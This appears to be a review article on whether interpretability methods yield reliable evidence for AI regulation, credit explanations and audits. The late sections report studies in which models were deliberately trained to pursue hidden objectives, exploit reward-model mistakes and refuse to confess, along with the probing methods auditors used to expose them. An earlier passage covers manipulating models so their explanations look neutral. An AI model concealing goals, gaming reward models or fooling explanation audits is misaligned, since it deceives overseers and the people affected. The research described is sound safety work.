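Analysts can also disagree because they test the same circuit differently. The most studied circuit in a language model performs what researchers call the indirect-object task, which means completing a sentence like "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with "Mary". A team led by Kevin Wang published a circuit for this task in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, and reported that the circuit recovered 87 per cent of the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one.

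To obtain such a figure, researchers have to disable the rest of the model by overwriting its activations (ablation). They can insert zeros, an average over many prompts or the activation from one altered prompt. They can overwrite whole components or only the connections between them, at every token or only at some. Miller and colleagues compared seven published studies and found that no two made all the same choices. When they varied the choices for the indirect-object circuit, some methods gave scores above 100 per cent and others below zero. A score above 100 per cent means the circuit prefers the right name more strongly than the full model does, and a negative score means it prefers the wrong name.

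The measured recovery also depends on whether analysts average across prompts before or after computing percentages. Suppose the full model scores the right name above the wrong one by 4 points on one prompt and by 1 on another, and the circuit does so by 3 and 2. Averaging first gives 2.5 points for both, a recovery of 100 per cent. Computing the percentage for each prompt first gives 75 and 200 per cent, which average 137.5. Miller and colleagues found the same effect in the real circuit, which also matched the model much better on some prompts than on others.

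One experiment by Miller and colleagues suggests why the methods disagree. They used a tiny model built from a known program that reports what proportion of the characters so far are the letter x. One connection in the model carries only information about position, which is the same for every input. Overwriting the connection with zeros destroys this information, so the connection counts as part of the circuit. It doesn't count when it is overwritten with the activation from another input, because the information stays intact. Once they matched the definition of the correct circuit to the ablation method, all three search algorithms they tried recovered it perfectly.

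The two methods therefore address different questions, because only one treats working out the position as part of the task rather than taking it for granted. Analysts can avoid this kind of false disagreement by stating their method, but that does not tell a supervisor which question is legally relevant. For most choices, Miller and colleagues see no clearly correct option.

### Mahale's measurement of disagreement

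Mahale estimated how much such choices matter to a document that a company might file under Annex IV of the AI Act. The study uses GPT-2 small, the indirect-object task and the software that Miller and colleagues released. It varies seven choices, with every option taken from published work:

- the method of scoring connections
- the method of ablation
- the altered prompts that supply replacement activations
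- the metric for judging the circuit
- the threshold for accepting it
- the wording of the prompts
- the random seed, which selects the prompts in the sample

Before the main run, Mahale registered a plan with 18,480 specifications, each a complete set of choices. One of the seven scoring methods crashed every time on the software's own standard task, which left 15,840 specifications. In 8,279 of these, no circuit met the threshold. The other 7,561 produced a claim.

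A fixed program then converted each circuit into a short statement for the people who oversee the system. The statement names the part of the model where the behaviour mainly arises (early, middle or late layers) and describes the circuit as sparse, moderate or distributed. Mahale did not use a language model to write the statements, because its variability would have been mixed up with the circuits' variability.

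The flip rate is the probability that two specifications, drawn at random, lead to different statements. If *N* is the number of specifications and *n<sub>c</sub>* the number that yield statement *c*, it is

$$F = 1 - \frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c-1)}{N(N-1)}.$$

Suppose ten analysts examine one model and split 4, 3, 2 and 1 across four statements. There are 10 × 9 = 90 ordered pairs of analysts. The two analysts agree in 4 × 3 + 3 × 2 + 2 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 20 of these pairs, so the flip rate is 1 − 20/90, or about 0.78. The modal share, the fraction of analysts who chose the most common statement, is 4/10, or 0.40.

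Mahale's specifications disagreed about as much as these ten analysts did, with a flip rate of 73.2 per cent and a modal share of 41.1 per cent. The most common statement attributed the behaviour to a distributed circuit in the early layers, and the next, with 28.5 per cent, to a sparse circuit in the late layers. Mahale observes that the two statements contradict each other.

Mahale calls evidence "filable" at a tolerance α if the modal share is at least 1 − α, and builds a filing protocol around this criterion. At a tolerance of 0.20, the loosest in the plan, eight of the ten analysts would have to agree. The modal share for GPT-2 was 41.1 per cent, far short of this. The vaguest statement tested, which had two options and was for a person affected by a decision, also fell short, at 72.9 per cent.

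As written, the criterion doesn't require the company to file the most common statement. A bank could pass because 85 per cent of analyses agree and then file a statement from the other 15 per cent, so an auditor would have to check which statement it filed.

### How much of the disagreement comes from circuit size

Mahale recalculated the flip rate in several ways to see whether a simple rule would fix the problem.

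| Pairs compared | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| All specifications | 73.2% |
| All specifications, size left out of the statement | 57.3% |
| Same metric | 59.4% |
| Same circuit size | 27.5% |
| Same circuit size, size left out of the statement | 27.1% |
| Random circuits of the same size | 42.3% |

Requiring everyone to use the same metric reduces disagreement between analysts more than standardising any of the other six choices, but most of the disagreement remains. The random seed hardly matters. Circuit size, which results from the seven choices, makes the largest difference. Discovered circuits are more stable than random ones of equal size, so they do carry information about the model.

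A third of the circuits in the study have 10 connections, and more than a quarter have 10,000, nearly a third of all the connections in the model. Mahale's counts imply that about two thirds of the "early, distributed" statements come from the 10,000-connection circuits. Much of the headline contradiction is therefore between descriptions of a tiny part of GPT-2 and descriptions of a large part of it. An auditor who saw only the filed statements would not notice this, though it would be obvious from the circuits themselves.

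Circuit size also affects the finding that the circuits barely overlap. The median pair shares 4 per cent of its connections, measured as the number in both circuits divided by the number in either. A circuit of 10 connections that lies entirely inside a circuit of 10,000 scores only 0.1 per cent on this measure, and about 18 per cent of all pairs combine these two sizes. The low median is therefore not enough to show that the circuits are unrelated.

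The figure of 27 per cent needs a similar correction, but upwards. All circuits with 5,000 connections led to the same statement, as did all those with 10,000, so pairs of these sizes never disagree and they pull the average down. Among circuits with at most 2,000 connections, the only ones small enough to explain anything, Mahale's table implies that pairs of equal size disagree about 45 per cent of the time. Analysts agree reliably only when their circuit takes in a large part of the model, and a supervisor learns very little from a statement that the behaviour is distributed over much of the model.

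### Different circuits, one mechanism

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) suggests that circuits with different connections may compute the same thing, which would make much of this disagreement harmless. The researchers extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models with between 70 million and 1.4 billion parameters. In the copying task they used, a model is given a sequence such as A B C D, some filler and then A B C, and must answer D. They varied only how common the words were in the training data.

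The circuits for rare and common words looked different, and those for rare words were larger. But connections found only with rare words also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In the four larger models, a core shared by most of the word groups recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal activations between word groups confirmed that the activations were interchangeable. Even repeated extractions with words of the same frequency gave different circuits that performed the same function.

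To check that the method could detect different mechanisms, Makou and colleagues also trained small networks to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. Direct tests had confirmed that six of these networks used different components for each rule, and the method detected the difference in all six. It may have missed small effects in the main experiment, because it had a good chance of detecting differences in accuracy only above roughly 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model.

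Mahale compares which individual prompts each pair of circuits gets right. On average, two circuits agree on 60 per cent of prompts, meaning that both are right or both are wrong, but circuits that are often right will often agree by chance. Two circuits that are each right 90 per cent of the time, independently, agree on 82 per cent of prompts. Cohen's kappa corrects for this, with 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The value was 0.015, and Mahale concludes that the circuits are not interchangeable.

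This answer is weaker than it looks. Accuracy ranged from 51 per cent for the smallest circuits to 95 per cent for the largest. If a right answer means preferring one of two names to the other, the smallest circuits were close to guessing, so a low kappa is to be expected. Kappa stayed below 0.05 for the large circuits too, but these make few mistakes, and small disturbances could decide which prompts they fail on. A low kappa shows that the circuits fail on different prompts, but not that they reach their correct answers by different mechanisms. Makou and colleagues tested that more directly with their swaps.

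The choice of search method may explain part of the conflict. Mahale relies on gradient-based methods. Makou and colleagues rejected one method of this kind because its circuits recovered only 2 to 15 per cent of their larger models' accuracy, while circuits of matching size from their preferred method recovered 79 to 99 per cent. A competent auditor would probably reject a circuit that performs no better than chance. A study that excluded such circuits might find less disagreement, though it would also have fewer small circuits to compare.

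Even if the reply is correct, it doesn't make circuits usable as audit evidence. Makou and colleagues warn against assuming that one discovered circuit uniquely identifies the mechanism. If two circuits in different layers do the same job, it is arbitrary to say that the behaviour arises in the early layers, even though both analysts have understood the model correctly. The researchers recommend extracting a circuit several times and keeping only the connections that appear in most runs. An auditor could do this, but it would take more computing time.

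### How far the result reaches

Mahale's study is a single-author preprint covering one task on one small, old model. It has not been peer reviewed, although peer review did not prevent the conflict over permutations. In larger models, analysts could disagree more about where a behaviour arises because there are more components, or less if one circuit dominates. Mahale preregistered a replication on Pythia-160m and promised to publish the result whatever it was, but had not run it when the preprint appeared in August 2026. Mahale does not seem to have published a result by early October.

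Another weakness is that the threshold rule discarded 52 per cent of the specifications, and did so unevenly. It removed 78 per cent of those that measured how well a circuit works alone, but only 0.3 per cent of those that used "comprehensiveness", which measures how much the model's performance drops without the circuit. Comprehensiveness specifications therefore make up 52 per cent of the results instead of the planned 25. Removing a few connections can break a behaviour that those connections could not produce alone, which may be why so many tiny, inaccurate circuits survived. Mahale disclosed the imbalance before the plan was final.

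The flip rate also doesn't predict how often two real auditors would disagree, because it gives every combination of settings equal weight, while real analysts tend to copy a few well-known studies. Their choices would probably vary less than the settings in Mahale's grid, unless they used methods that the software doesn't include. The study does show that published practice leaves enough freedom for a company to obtain contradictory statements about one model and file the one it prefers.

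A regulator could remove analysts' freedom to choose settings by prescribing all of them. Prescribing only the choices that most affect the circuit would be a mistake. Ablation and the altered prompts together explain 79 per cent of the variation in circuit size, but the metric, which explains under 1 per cent, has the greatest effect on the statement about the model. If every setting were prescribed, analysts would agree because they followed the same convention, and that convention would also determine which question the circuit answers. For the lending assistant, changing the statement may be more useful. Analysts who disagree about layers could still agree on whether the model's decisions depend on the applicant's name, which is all the audit criterion covers. Mahale's method could measure the flip rate of such a statement, but the study didn't test any statements of that kind.

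## Explanations of single decisions in credit, insurance and employment

Lenders had to give refused applicants a reason long before researchers began looking for circuits in language models. To explain a refusal, analysts need to agree only on which facts counted against the applicant, not on a circuit. Banks and insurers often use feature attribution to look for those facts. Whether an attribution is good enough depends on what the applicant has a right to be told, which differs between European and American law.

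### What a refused applicant can demand

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the role an AI system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies when the decision is based on the output of a listed high-risk system, has legal or similarly significant effects and, in the person's view, harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The listed uses include recruitment, credit assessment and the pricing of life and health insurance, but not motor insurance. The deployer must give the explanation, so a refused borrower would ask the bank for it even if another company had built the lending assistant.

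The article applies only where other EU law does not already provide the right. For fully automated decisions, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) often does. The leading case began when an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her credit standing insufficient. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the judgment, explains that Dun & Bradstreet must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that she can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough. It could be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. A company that claims the information contains trade secrets must show it to a court or supervisory authority, which then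 weighs the company's interests against the customer's.

Because of the word "actually", a plausible account of how such scores usually work would not meet the duty. Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* adds that if the real profile differs from the result the company gave the customer, the company must also explain the difference.

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the rule that implements it, Regulation B, require lenders to give specific reasons for refusing credit. According to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored, and must include every principal one. *Comment for 1002.9* adds that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant. The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the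 person, so it can give "length of residence" as a reason instead of "too short a period of residence". This explanation is much less detailed than the one the European court requires, but it must still be true of the system that made the decision.

Two CFPB circulars applied these rules to complex models. In *Circular 2022-03* (2022), the CFPB held that a lender cannot use the opacity of its technology as an excuse. It added in a note that explanations produced after the fact only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to validate the approximation, which may be impossible for some models. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023–03* (2023) covered AI and the Bureau's sample forms. The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025 in a Federal Register notice (2025), and Morgan Lewis' *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining* still listed them as withdrawn in April 2026.

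Lenders must still give reasons, because the statute, Regulation B and the commentary remain in force. But the CFPB also said in the notice that it was reducing its enforcement to what statutes require, so a lender that gives careless reasons now faces less risk of enforcement by the CFPB. The CFPB described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final".

Colorado's law on automated decisions covers employers as well as lenders. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 if the state finishes its rules in time, according to Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act*. The state has since adopted rules, which extend to loan servicing and debt collection, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). If an automated system materially influences a decision against a job applicant, the employer has 30 days to describe the decision and the system's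 role in plain language, as Venable's *Colorado's New AI Law* (2026) explains. The applicant can also ask how to correct wrong personal data. This is closer to Article 86 than to Regulation B, since the employer has to describe the system's role but doesn't have to rank the factors behind the decision.

### How SHAP and LIME produce a reason

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, relies on a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings among its members. Here the members are the model's inputs. The winnings are the difference between the model's score for the applicant and its score for a reference case, called the baseline. For a model with *n* inputs, the share of input *i* is

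$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr],$$

where *N* is the set of all inputs and *v*(*S*) is the score when the inputs in *S* have the applicant's values and the rest have the baseline's. In words, the analyst turns the baseline into the applicant one input at a time, notes how much the score moves at each step, and averages over every possible order.

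Suppose a bank multiplies income in thousands of dollars by years of credit history and approves anyone who scores at least 280. This is cruder than any real bank's score, to keep the arithmetic easy to check. An applicant with an income of $30,000 and five years of credit history scores 150, so the bank refuses the loan. The baseline for comparison is an applicant with $50,000 and six years, who scores 300 and just passes.

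If the analyst changes income first, the score falls by 120 points, from 300 to 180, and changing the history then lowers it by another 30. In the other order, changing the history lowers the score by 50 points, and changing income then lowers it by 100. Income's share is therefore the average of 120 and 100, or 110 points, and the history's is the average of 30 and 50, or 40. The two shares add up to the full 150-point gap, and the bank would give income as the main reason.

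With 20 inputs there are more than a million subsets, so software usually estimates the shares from a sample or uses the structure of a particular type of model. Sampling adds some random error, but the choices an analyst makes before the calculation can matter more.

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, has no baseline of this kind. In the simplest version, the analyst makes many slightly altered copies of the application, runs them through the model and fits a linear formula to the results, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original. This formula serves as the explanation. Near the refused applicant, it gives about 5 points for each extra thousand dollars and 30 for each extra year.

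To rank the two, the analyst has to put them on a common scale, for instance by multiplying each figure by how much the input typically varies between applicants. If incomes vary by about $10,000 and histories by about four years, income counts for 50 points and history for 120, so credit history is now the main reason. Both calculations are correct. SHAP divides up the difference in score between this applicant and another one, while LIME measures how sensitive the score is to small changes around this applicant.

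### Baselines and correlated inputs

SHAP can also give conflicting explanations of the same decision when the baseline changes. The bank might compare the refused applicant with a typical applicant instead of someone who just passed. Suppose the typical applicant earns less, $40,000, but has ten years of credit history.

| Baseline | Baseline's score | Points lost to income | Points lost to history | Main reason |
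|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just approved: $50,000, 6 years | 300 | 110 | 40 | Income |
| Typical applicant: $40,000, 10 years | 400 | 75 | 175 | Credit history |

American rules allow both comparisons. Under the CFPB's commentary, a lender can base its reasons on how far the applicant's points for each factor fall below the average of people at or slightly above the pass mark, or below the average of all applicants. The drafters presumably had in mind the traditional scorecard, which adds up points for each factor. For a scorecard, these two methods give exactly the Shapley shares under two different baselines, because the order of the steps doesn't matter when points are only added.

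In the two-factor example, the bank could avoid the problem by stating both reasons. When there are 30 factors and the bank can state only about four, the comparison group determines which ones the applicant isn't told about. An auditor can check whether the bank used the same group for everyone or picked whichever gave the more convenient reason, but only if the bank recorded its choice.

Correlated inputs cause a different problem, because it can be unclear how much of a score to attribute to each one. Suppose a model gives 100 points for a high income and 0 for a low one, and ignores the county listed on the applicant's form. Half the applicants have low incomes and live in county A, and the other half have high incomes and live in county B. The average score is 50, so a low-income applicant from county A scores 50 points below average. An explanation of that score has to settle how much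 of the difference, if any, to attribute to the county.

One version of SHAP fills in unknown inputs by drawing them from the whole pool, regardless of the known ones. Knowing only the county then leaves the expected score at 50, so this version attributes the whole 50-point drop to income and none of it to the county. Another version draws the unknown inputs from people who share the known ones. Living in county A then implies a low income and a score of 0, so this version attributes 25 points to each input.

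The first answer is better for an American refusal notice, because the reasons must relate to factors the model actually scored. However, computing it requires running the model on high earners from county A, who do not exist in the data, and a complex model's output may be meaningless for people unlike any in its training data.

The second answer would mislead the applicant but could help an auditor who wants to know whether refusals correlate with geography. PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (November 2026) reported a Federal Reserve warning that rent and employment records can also act as proxies in unfair lending.

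### Disagreement and manipulation in practice

These conflicts also occur outside invented examples. In the best-known study, *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists, most of whom had encountered contradictory explanations, and compared six attribution methods on four datasets. One of their measures is the share of the most important features that two explanations have in common. If only the top feature is counted, the LIME and SHAP explanations of the refused loan, with the just-approved baseline, score zero on this measure. The study predates the use of large language models for such decisions, but the definitions of SHAP and LIME have not changed, so better models alone would not make them agree.

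When explanations disagree, a company can choose among them. Sengupta and colleagues warn of something worse, that a developer can game SHAP by building a model to produce misleading explanations. Insurers often document a pricing model with partial dependence plots, curves that show how the average prediction changes with one input, such as a driver's age. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2025) similarly found that someone can modify a model so that its plot looks neutral on age while its predictions for real policyholders stay almost unchanged. In an article for the Wharton School, Huang and Hooker call this practice "interpretability arbitrage".

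The result concerns partial dependence plots and does not by itself discredit SHAP or LIME. It shows that such manipulation is possible but includes no estimate of how often insurers do it. The possibility alone makes a plot supplied by the company less useful to an auditor, because a neutral plot could come from a neutral model or a modified one. Huang and Hooker advise checking the model's actual outputs for defined groups of real customers, which requires no interpretability.

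### When another method serves the duty better

A lender can avoid approximate explanations by using a model that people can read directly, such as a scorecard or a short list of rules. This is the safest way to meet Regulation B's accuracy requirement, because the reasons come from the same points that produced the decision. It also addresses the concern about validation in the withdrawn 2022 circular. The lender still has to choose a comparison group and, under the GDPR, explain the table of points in words the applicant can follow.

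Loss of accuracy is the usual objection to simple models, and the size of the loss depends on the lender's data. A scorecard also can't process a letter from an employer, so a bank might use a language model to grade the applicant's job stability from the letter and then enter the grade in a scorecard. If the bank refused the applicant because of that grade, "job stability" would be a true reason, and American rules would not require the bank to explain how the model produced the grade. A European applicant could reasonably ask for that explanation.

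A counterfactual explanation shows the applicant what would have changed the outcome. In the example above, the bank would have approved the loan if the applicant had earned $56,000 with the same credit history, or had nine years and four months of credit history with the same income. This fits the European duty better than an attribution does, since the Court of Justice suggested this type of information and the applicant can use it to contest the decision. It is also easier to audit, because anyone with black-box access can enter the altered application and see whether the model approves it.

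Many different changes would have led to approval, so the bank still has to choose which ones to report. If it mentions only the higher income, the applicant may not learn that a short credit history was a principal reason for the denial, and the notice would then not satisfy Regulation B. A list of changes also does not always reveal which data the system used, so under the GDPR the bank may have to provide both a counterfactual and a description of the procedure.

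Testing outcomes by group serves a different duty, the ban on discrimination, and does not explain why a particular person was refused. It is far better evidence of compliance with that ban than any attribution. A bank can give thousands of accurate individual reasons and still refuse one group much more often, which only a comparison of groups would reveal. The matched pairs of applications that Tripathy and Buckmann used test only whether the name alone changes a decision, so they would miss a gap that arises through income or county.

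The legal weight of a gap between groups now depends on where the lender operates. A CFPB rule that took effect on 21 July 2026 states that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not recognise liability for unequal effects alone, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*. Mondaq's *Advocacy Groups And Private Companies File Lawsuit Against Revised ECOA Rule* reports that neutral-looking criteria remain unlawful if the lender designed or applied them as proxies intended to favour or harm a protected group. Advocacy groups and private companies are challenging the rule in court.

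Several states have departed from the federal rule. The Legal 500's *Consumer Finance Regulatory And Litigation News And Trends* (2026) reports that 14 state attorneys general have reaffirmed their commitment to protections against unequal effects, and Illinois has enacted such a standard for credit, according to Ballard Spahr's *Mortgage Banking Update* (2026). Under the federal rule, the auditor examines the lender's intention rather than the size of the gap. An attribution that gives heavy weight to a suspicious input might prompt that inquiry, but the lender's emails and design documents would probably be better evidence of intent.

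### What bank supervisors expect of models

Explanations of single decisions concern the applicant, but bank supervisors also want to know whether the model as a whole is sound. In April 2026 the three main US banking agencies replaced their 2011 guidance on the subject. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) describes good practice for validating a model before first use, monitoring it afterwards and having independent experts challenge it. Under the guidance, validators should assess a model's design and assumptions and compare its outputs with what later happened, such as which borrowers repaid. Where reviewing the theory behind a model is less practical, they may use "interpretability measures" or compare the model with others.

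Interpretability is therefore one option for validators, and the guidance sets no standard for how faithful or stable the results must be. The guidance is also not binding, and the agencies state that non-compliance will not lead to supervisory criticism. They can still act against violations of law and unsafe practices that result from poor model management. They expect the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

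In a footnote, the agencies exclude generative and agentic AI, such as the lending assistant, from the guidance because the technology is new and changing quickly. They leave each bank to choose suitable controls through its own governance. A bank that replaces its scorecard with a language model therefore moves from a model the guidance covers to one it doesn't, and the reasons for a refusal become harder to check. The bank must give accurate reasons for a refusal with either model.

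*Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, withdrew 1997 examination guidance on credit-scoring models. The bulletin also announced that the agencies would soon ask for public comments on banks' use of AI. By November, PYMNTS reported that the OCC was giving examiners a framework for reviewing AI.

The UK Prudential Regulation Authority's SS1/23, *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), took effect in May 2024 and applies to banks with permission to calculate their capital requirements using their own models. Its five principles cover identifying and ranking models, governance, development and use, independent validation, and measures to limit the remaining risk. When ranking a model, a bank may consider interpretability and explainability in judging how complex the model is, and higher-ranked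 models should receive more rigorous validation. An opaque lending model would therefore attract more scrutiny, but the bank could respond with better outcome tests or tighter limits on the model's use, without producing an attribution.

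## How well interpretability tools find hidden behaviour

An auditor checking a claim of absence, such as that the lending assistant has no secret instruction to favour certain borrowers, has to find any problem before explaining it, whereas a refused applicant already knows which decision needs explaining. Premise 3 of the argument for interpretability is that the tools can find such problems. Researchers can't test this premise on an ordinary model, because when a search finds nothing, they can't tell whether the model is clean or the search failed.

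In an auditing game, one group secretly trains a behaviour into a model, and investigators who know nothing about the training try to find it. The first group knows the right answer, so it can check the investigators' findings. Running many of these games gives an estimate of a method's sensitivity, the share of hidden behaviours it detects.

### Building a model with a secret

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein et al., 2025) describes the best-known game, which took place at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. The hidden objective concerns a common training method, in which developers have a second model, called a reward model, score a chatbot's answers in imitation of human judgement, and then train the chatbot to earn higher scores. Reward models make mistakes, so a chatbot with information about those mistakes could pursue high scores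 instead of good answers. Marks and colleagues invented 52 such mistakes. For example, reward models supposedly give higher scores to recipes with chocolate, even where it doesn't belong, and lower scores to answers that advise people to see a doctor.

The researchers trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on made-up articles, abstracts and memos that presented the 52 mistakes as fact, and then trained it to exploit 47 of them. At first the model sometimes admitted what it was doing, so they made one of the 47 mistakes a harsh penalty for such admissions. They also trained it on conversations in which someone tries to extract the secret.

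The researchers also had to confirm that they had given the model a general objective, not just 47 separate habits. After training, the model exploited the remaining five mistakes much more often than before, although the training contained no examples of this. It also exploited new mistakes described in a prompt. These results are good evidence that its objective was to do whatever it believed reward models rate highly. Without such a check, the graders might not know the right answer.

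### Four teams and one model

Four teams investigated the model. They had to explain its odd habit of ending poems with verses about the poem itself, and list other behaviours with the same cause. To be correct, a team had to attribute the behaviours to the mistakes of reward models and name more than 90 per cent of those mistakes.

| Team | Access | Route to the answer | Researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
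| 1 | Weights, training data, SAEs | An SAE feature for reward-model mistakes | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights, training data, SAEs | Prefilled answers, then the same kind of feature | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and training data, no SAEs | Prefilled answers and keyword searches | 10 |
| 4 | Chat access only | Did not find it | More than 70 |

Three teams succeeded, all by finding the made-up documents, which accounted for about one in 10,000 texts in the data they received. They could then read the list of mistakes or ask the model for it. Team 4 identified fewer than 15 per cent of the behaviours.

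One researcher on Team 1 entered the sentence "The assistant is an AI model that exhibits potentially concerning behaviors" and inspected the SAE features active on it. One feature responded to text about mistakes in reward models, and the training texts that activated it most were the made-up documents.

Team 2 began by chatting with the model and noting its quirks. The team found a feature that was active when the model abruptly changed the subject, for instance to recommend a film, and then examined similar features. One of these led the team to training examples in which the researchers had accidentally left traces of the model's private reasoning. The team used those traces to extract more quirks, listed them in a prompt, and found the feature for reward-model mistakes among the eight most active features.

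Team 3 could have used the weights but relied on chat. It mainly used prefilling, which means writing the beginning of the model's answer and letting the model continue. The team presented the opening "As I plan my response, I should remember not to mention" as private notes and collected hundreds of continuations. Some mentioned reward models and an Oxford study, the fictional source of the 52 mistakes. The team was about to search the training data for these terms when it found the relevant documents by searching for an invented person's name that they happened to reuse.

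### Sparse autoencoders or training data?

Team 1's time of 90 minutes is weaker evidence for SAEs than it appears, because the team was created after its result was known. Marks and colleagues had planned a single team with SAEs, but a researcher in New York solved the game before most of the Californian members were awake. They made that researcher Team 1 and let the others continue as Team 2. The 90 minutes are therefore the best individual performance in a larger group. Team 2 needed 31 researcher-hours with SAEs, while Team 3 needed 10 without them.

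The effect of the tools also can't be separated from the effect of the data in this game. Every team with SAEs also had the training data, and no team had the weights alone. The SAEs also depended on the data, because the teams trained them on a mixture that included the made-up documents and interpreted each feature by looking at the texts that activated it. Team 3 succeeded with chat and data, while Team 4 failed with chat alone. This suggests that the data was decisive, although Team 4 consisted of outsiders and the teams differed in size and experience.

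A later check weakened the case for SAEs further. Marks and colleagues tried semantic search, which ranks texts by how close their meaning is to a query and doesn't use the audited model. When they used Team 1's sentence as the query, a made-up document ranked 20th, whereas Team 1's researcher had gone through almost 200 features before reaching the right one.

SAEs did better than semantic search when the auditor didn't know what to look for. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), a summary for general readers, gives the example of an omelette recipe to which the model added chocolate. A semantic search using the recipe as the query returns other recipes, but the SAE features active while the model writes the recipe include some about reward-model mistakes. According to the summary, switching these features on and off shows that they cause the model to add chocolate.

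Marks and colleagues are more cautious about causation in the full paper. Strengthening a relevant feature often unexpectedly made the behaviour less likely, and they did not know why. Ranking features by the size of their effect, regardless of direction, did identify the right ones, but only with strong interventions. They also already knew the answer when they ran these tests. They conclude that interpretability can in principle help such audits, but that more blind games are needed to find out whether it does in practice.

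Two later projects address parts of this problem. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) rebuilt the model on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and examined it with a ready-made SAE whose training data did not include the made-up documents. One feature was active where the model exploited several of the mistakes. But in the original Llama, that feature responds mainly to chemistry and other technical text, so an auditor could easily have overlooked it. The replication did not include a blind game.

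Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) introduces a tool that turns a model's activations into readable text. In the accompanying paper, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, AI agents with the tool outperformed the baselines in auditing a deliberately misaligned model, and could succeed without its training data. No team in the original game succeeded with interpretability tools but without training data. The result matters for outside auditors because they seldom receive training data. The evidence so far comes from the tool's own developers.

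### Automated investigators

A person can play a given auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Marks and colleagues had only four teams, so they could not tell whether a team did better because of its method or because of luck. AI agents can replay the same game from scratch any number of times, so researchers can compare how often the agents succeed with and without a tool.

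Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes an agent that played the same game using chat, searches of the training data and interpretability tools. It won in 13 per cent of runs. Its main weakness was settling on an early hypothesis and sticking with it. When many agents ran in parallel and another agent combined their findings and directed further work, the success rate rose to 42 per cent.

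Pooling helps partly because it gives more chances to be right. Four independent attempts, each with a 13 per cent chance of success, would produce at least one right answer about 43 per cent of the time. An auditor would still have to recognise the right answer among the wrong ones, which the combining agent evidently did in some cases.

Anthropic found that interpretability tools and semantic search were both key to winning the game, so the agent's results do not show how much the tools contributed and how much the data did, either. The researchers had used the same game while developing the agent. They took precautions against tailoring the agent to it, but warn that the win rates of 13 and 42 per cent may not be representative of other games.

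### AuditBench

Testing a tool on one model with one hidden behaviour is a narrow basis for judging it. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in almost every conversation. Others appear only in particular contexts. For example, some models favour Russia's interests when discussing foreign policy, and others give only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic.

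Each behaviour comes in four versions because the researchers varied the training in two ways. They taught the behaviour with either documents that describe it or conversations that demonstrate it. They then trained the model not to confess. The milder form of this training used only examples of keeping the behaviour secret, and the stronger form also penalised the model for examples of revealing it.

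The investigator was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the target and write its instructions. In 12 of the 13 tool configurations it had one additional tool:

- four black-box tools: prefilling, having the model write the user's next message, having it continue plain text outside the chat format, and reading results from Petri, an automated red-teaming agent
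- three "scaffolded" black-box tools, in which another model writes many varied inputs for one of these techniques, runs them all and returns the answers
- five white-box tools: two kinds of steering, SAEs, activation oracles and the logit lens, which translates activations at a middle layer into the words they would produce as output

The agent made up to ten guesses at the end of each run, and another language model judged whether any was right. Each configuration had 16 runs per model, or 896 in total. The scoring is generous, since an auditor who reported one true suspicion and nine false ones would create a lot of work for the bank.

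In their March 2026 blog post, Sheshadri and colleagues put the success rate with chat alone at about 37 per cent, but the current version of the paper gives 35.5 per cent. The scaffolded tools did best, with 58.0 per cent for continuing plain text, 53.2 per cent for writing the user's messages and 51.6 per cent for prefilling. Without scaffolding, the same three techniques were no better than chat alone. The scaffolded tools may have done better partly because they could produce more text, since the agent could write only 25,000 tokens per run but its tools' output didn't count towards this limit.

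White-box tools helped mainly on the easier models:

| How the model learned the behaviour | Training against confession | White-box average, compared with chat alone | Best scaffolded tool: continuing plain text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Milder | 6.7 points higher | 86.6% success |
| Documents | Stronger | 3.5 points lower | 82.6% success |
| Demonstrations | Milder | Within 1 point | Modest gain |
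| Demonstrations | Stronger | 3.8 points lower | At most 2.1 points above chat alone |

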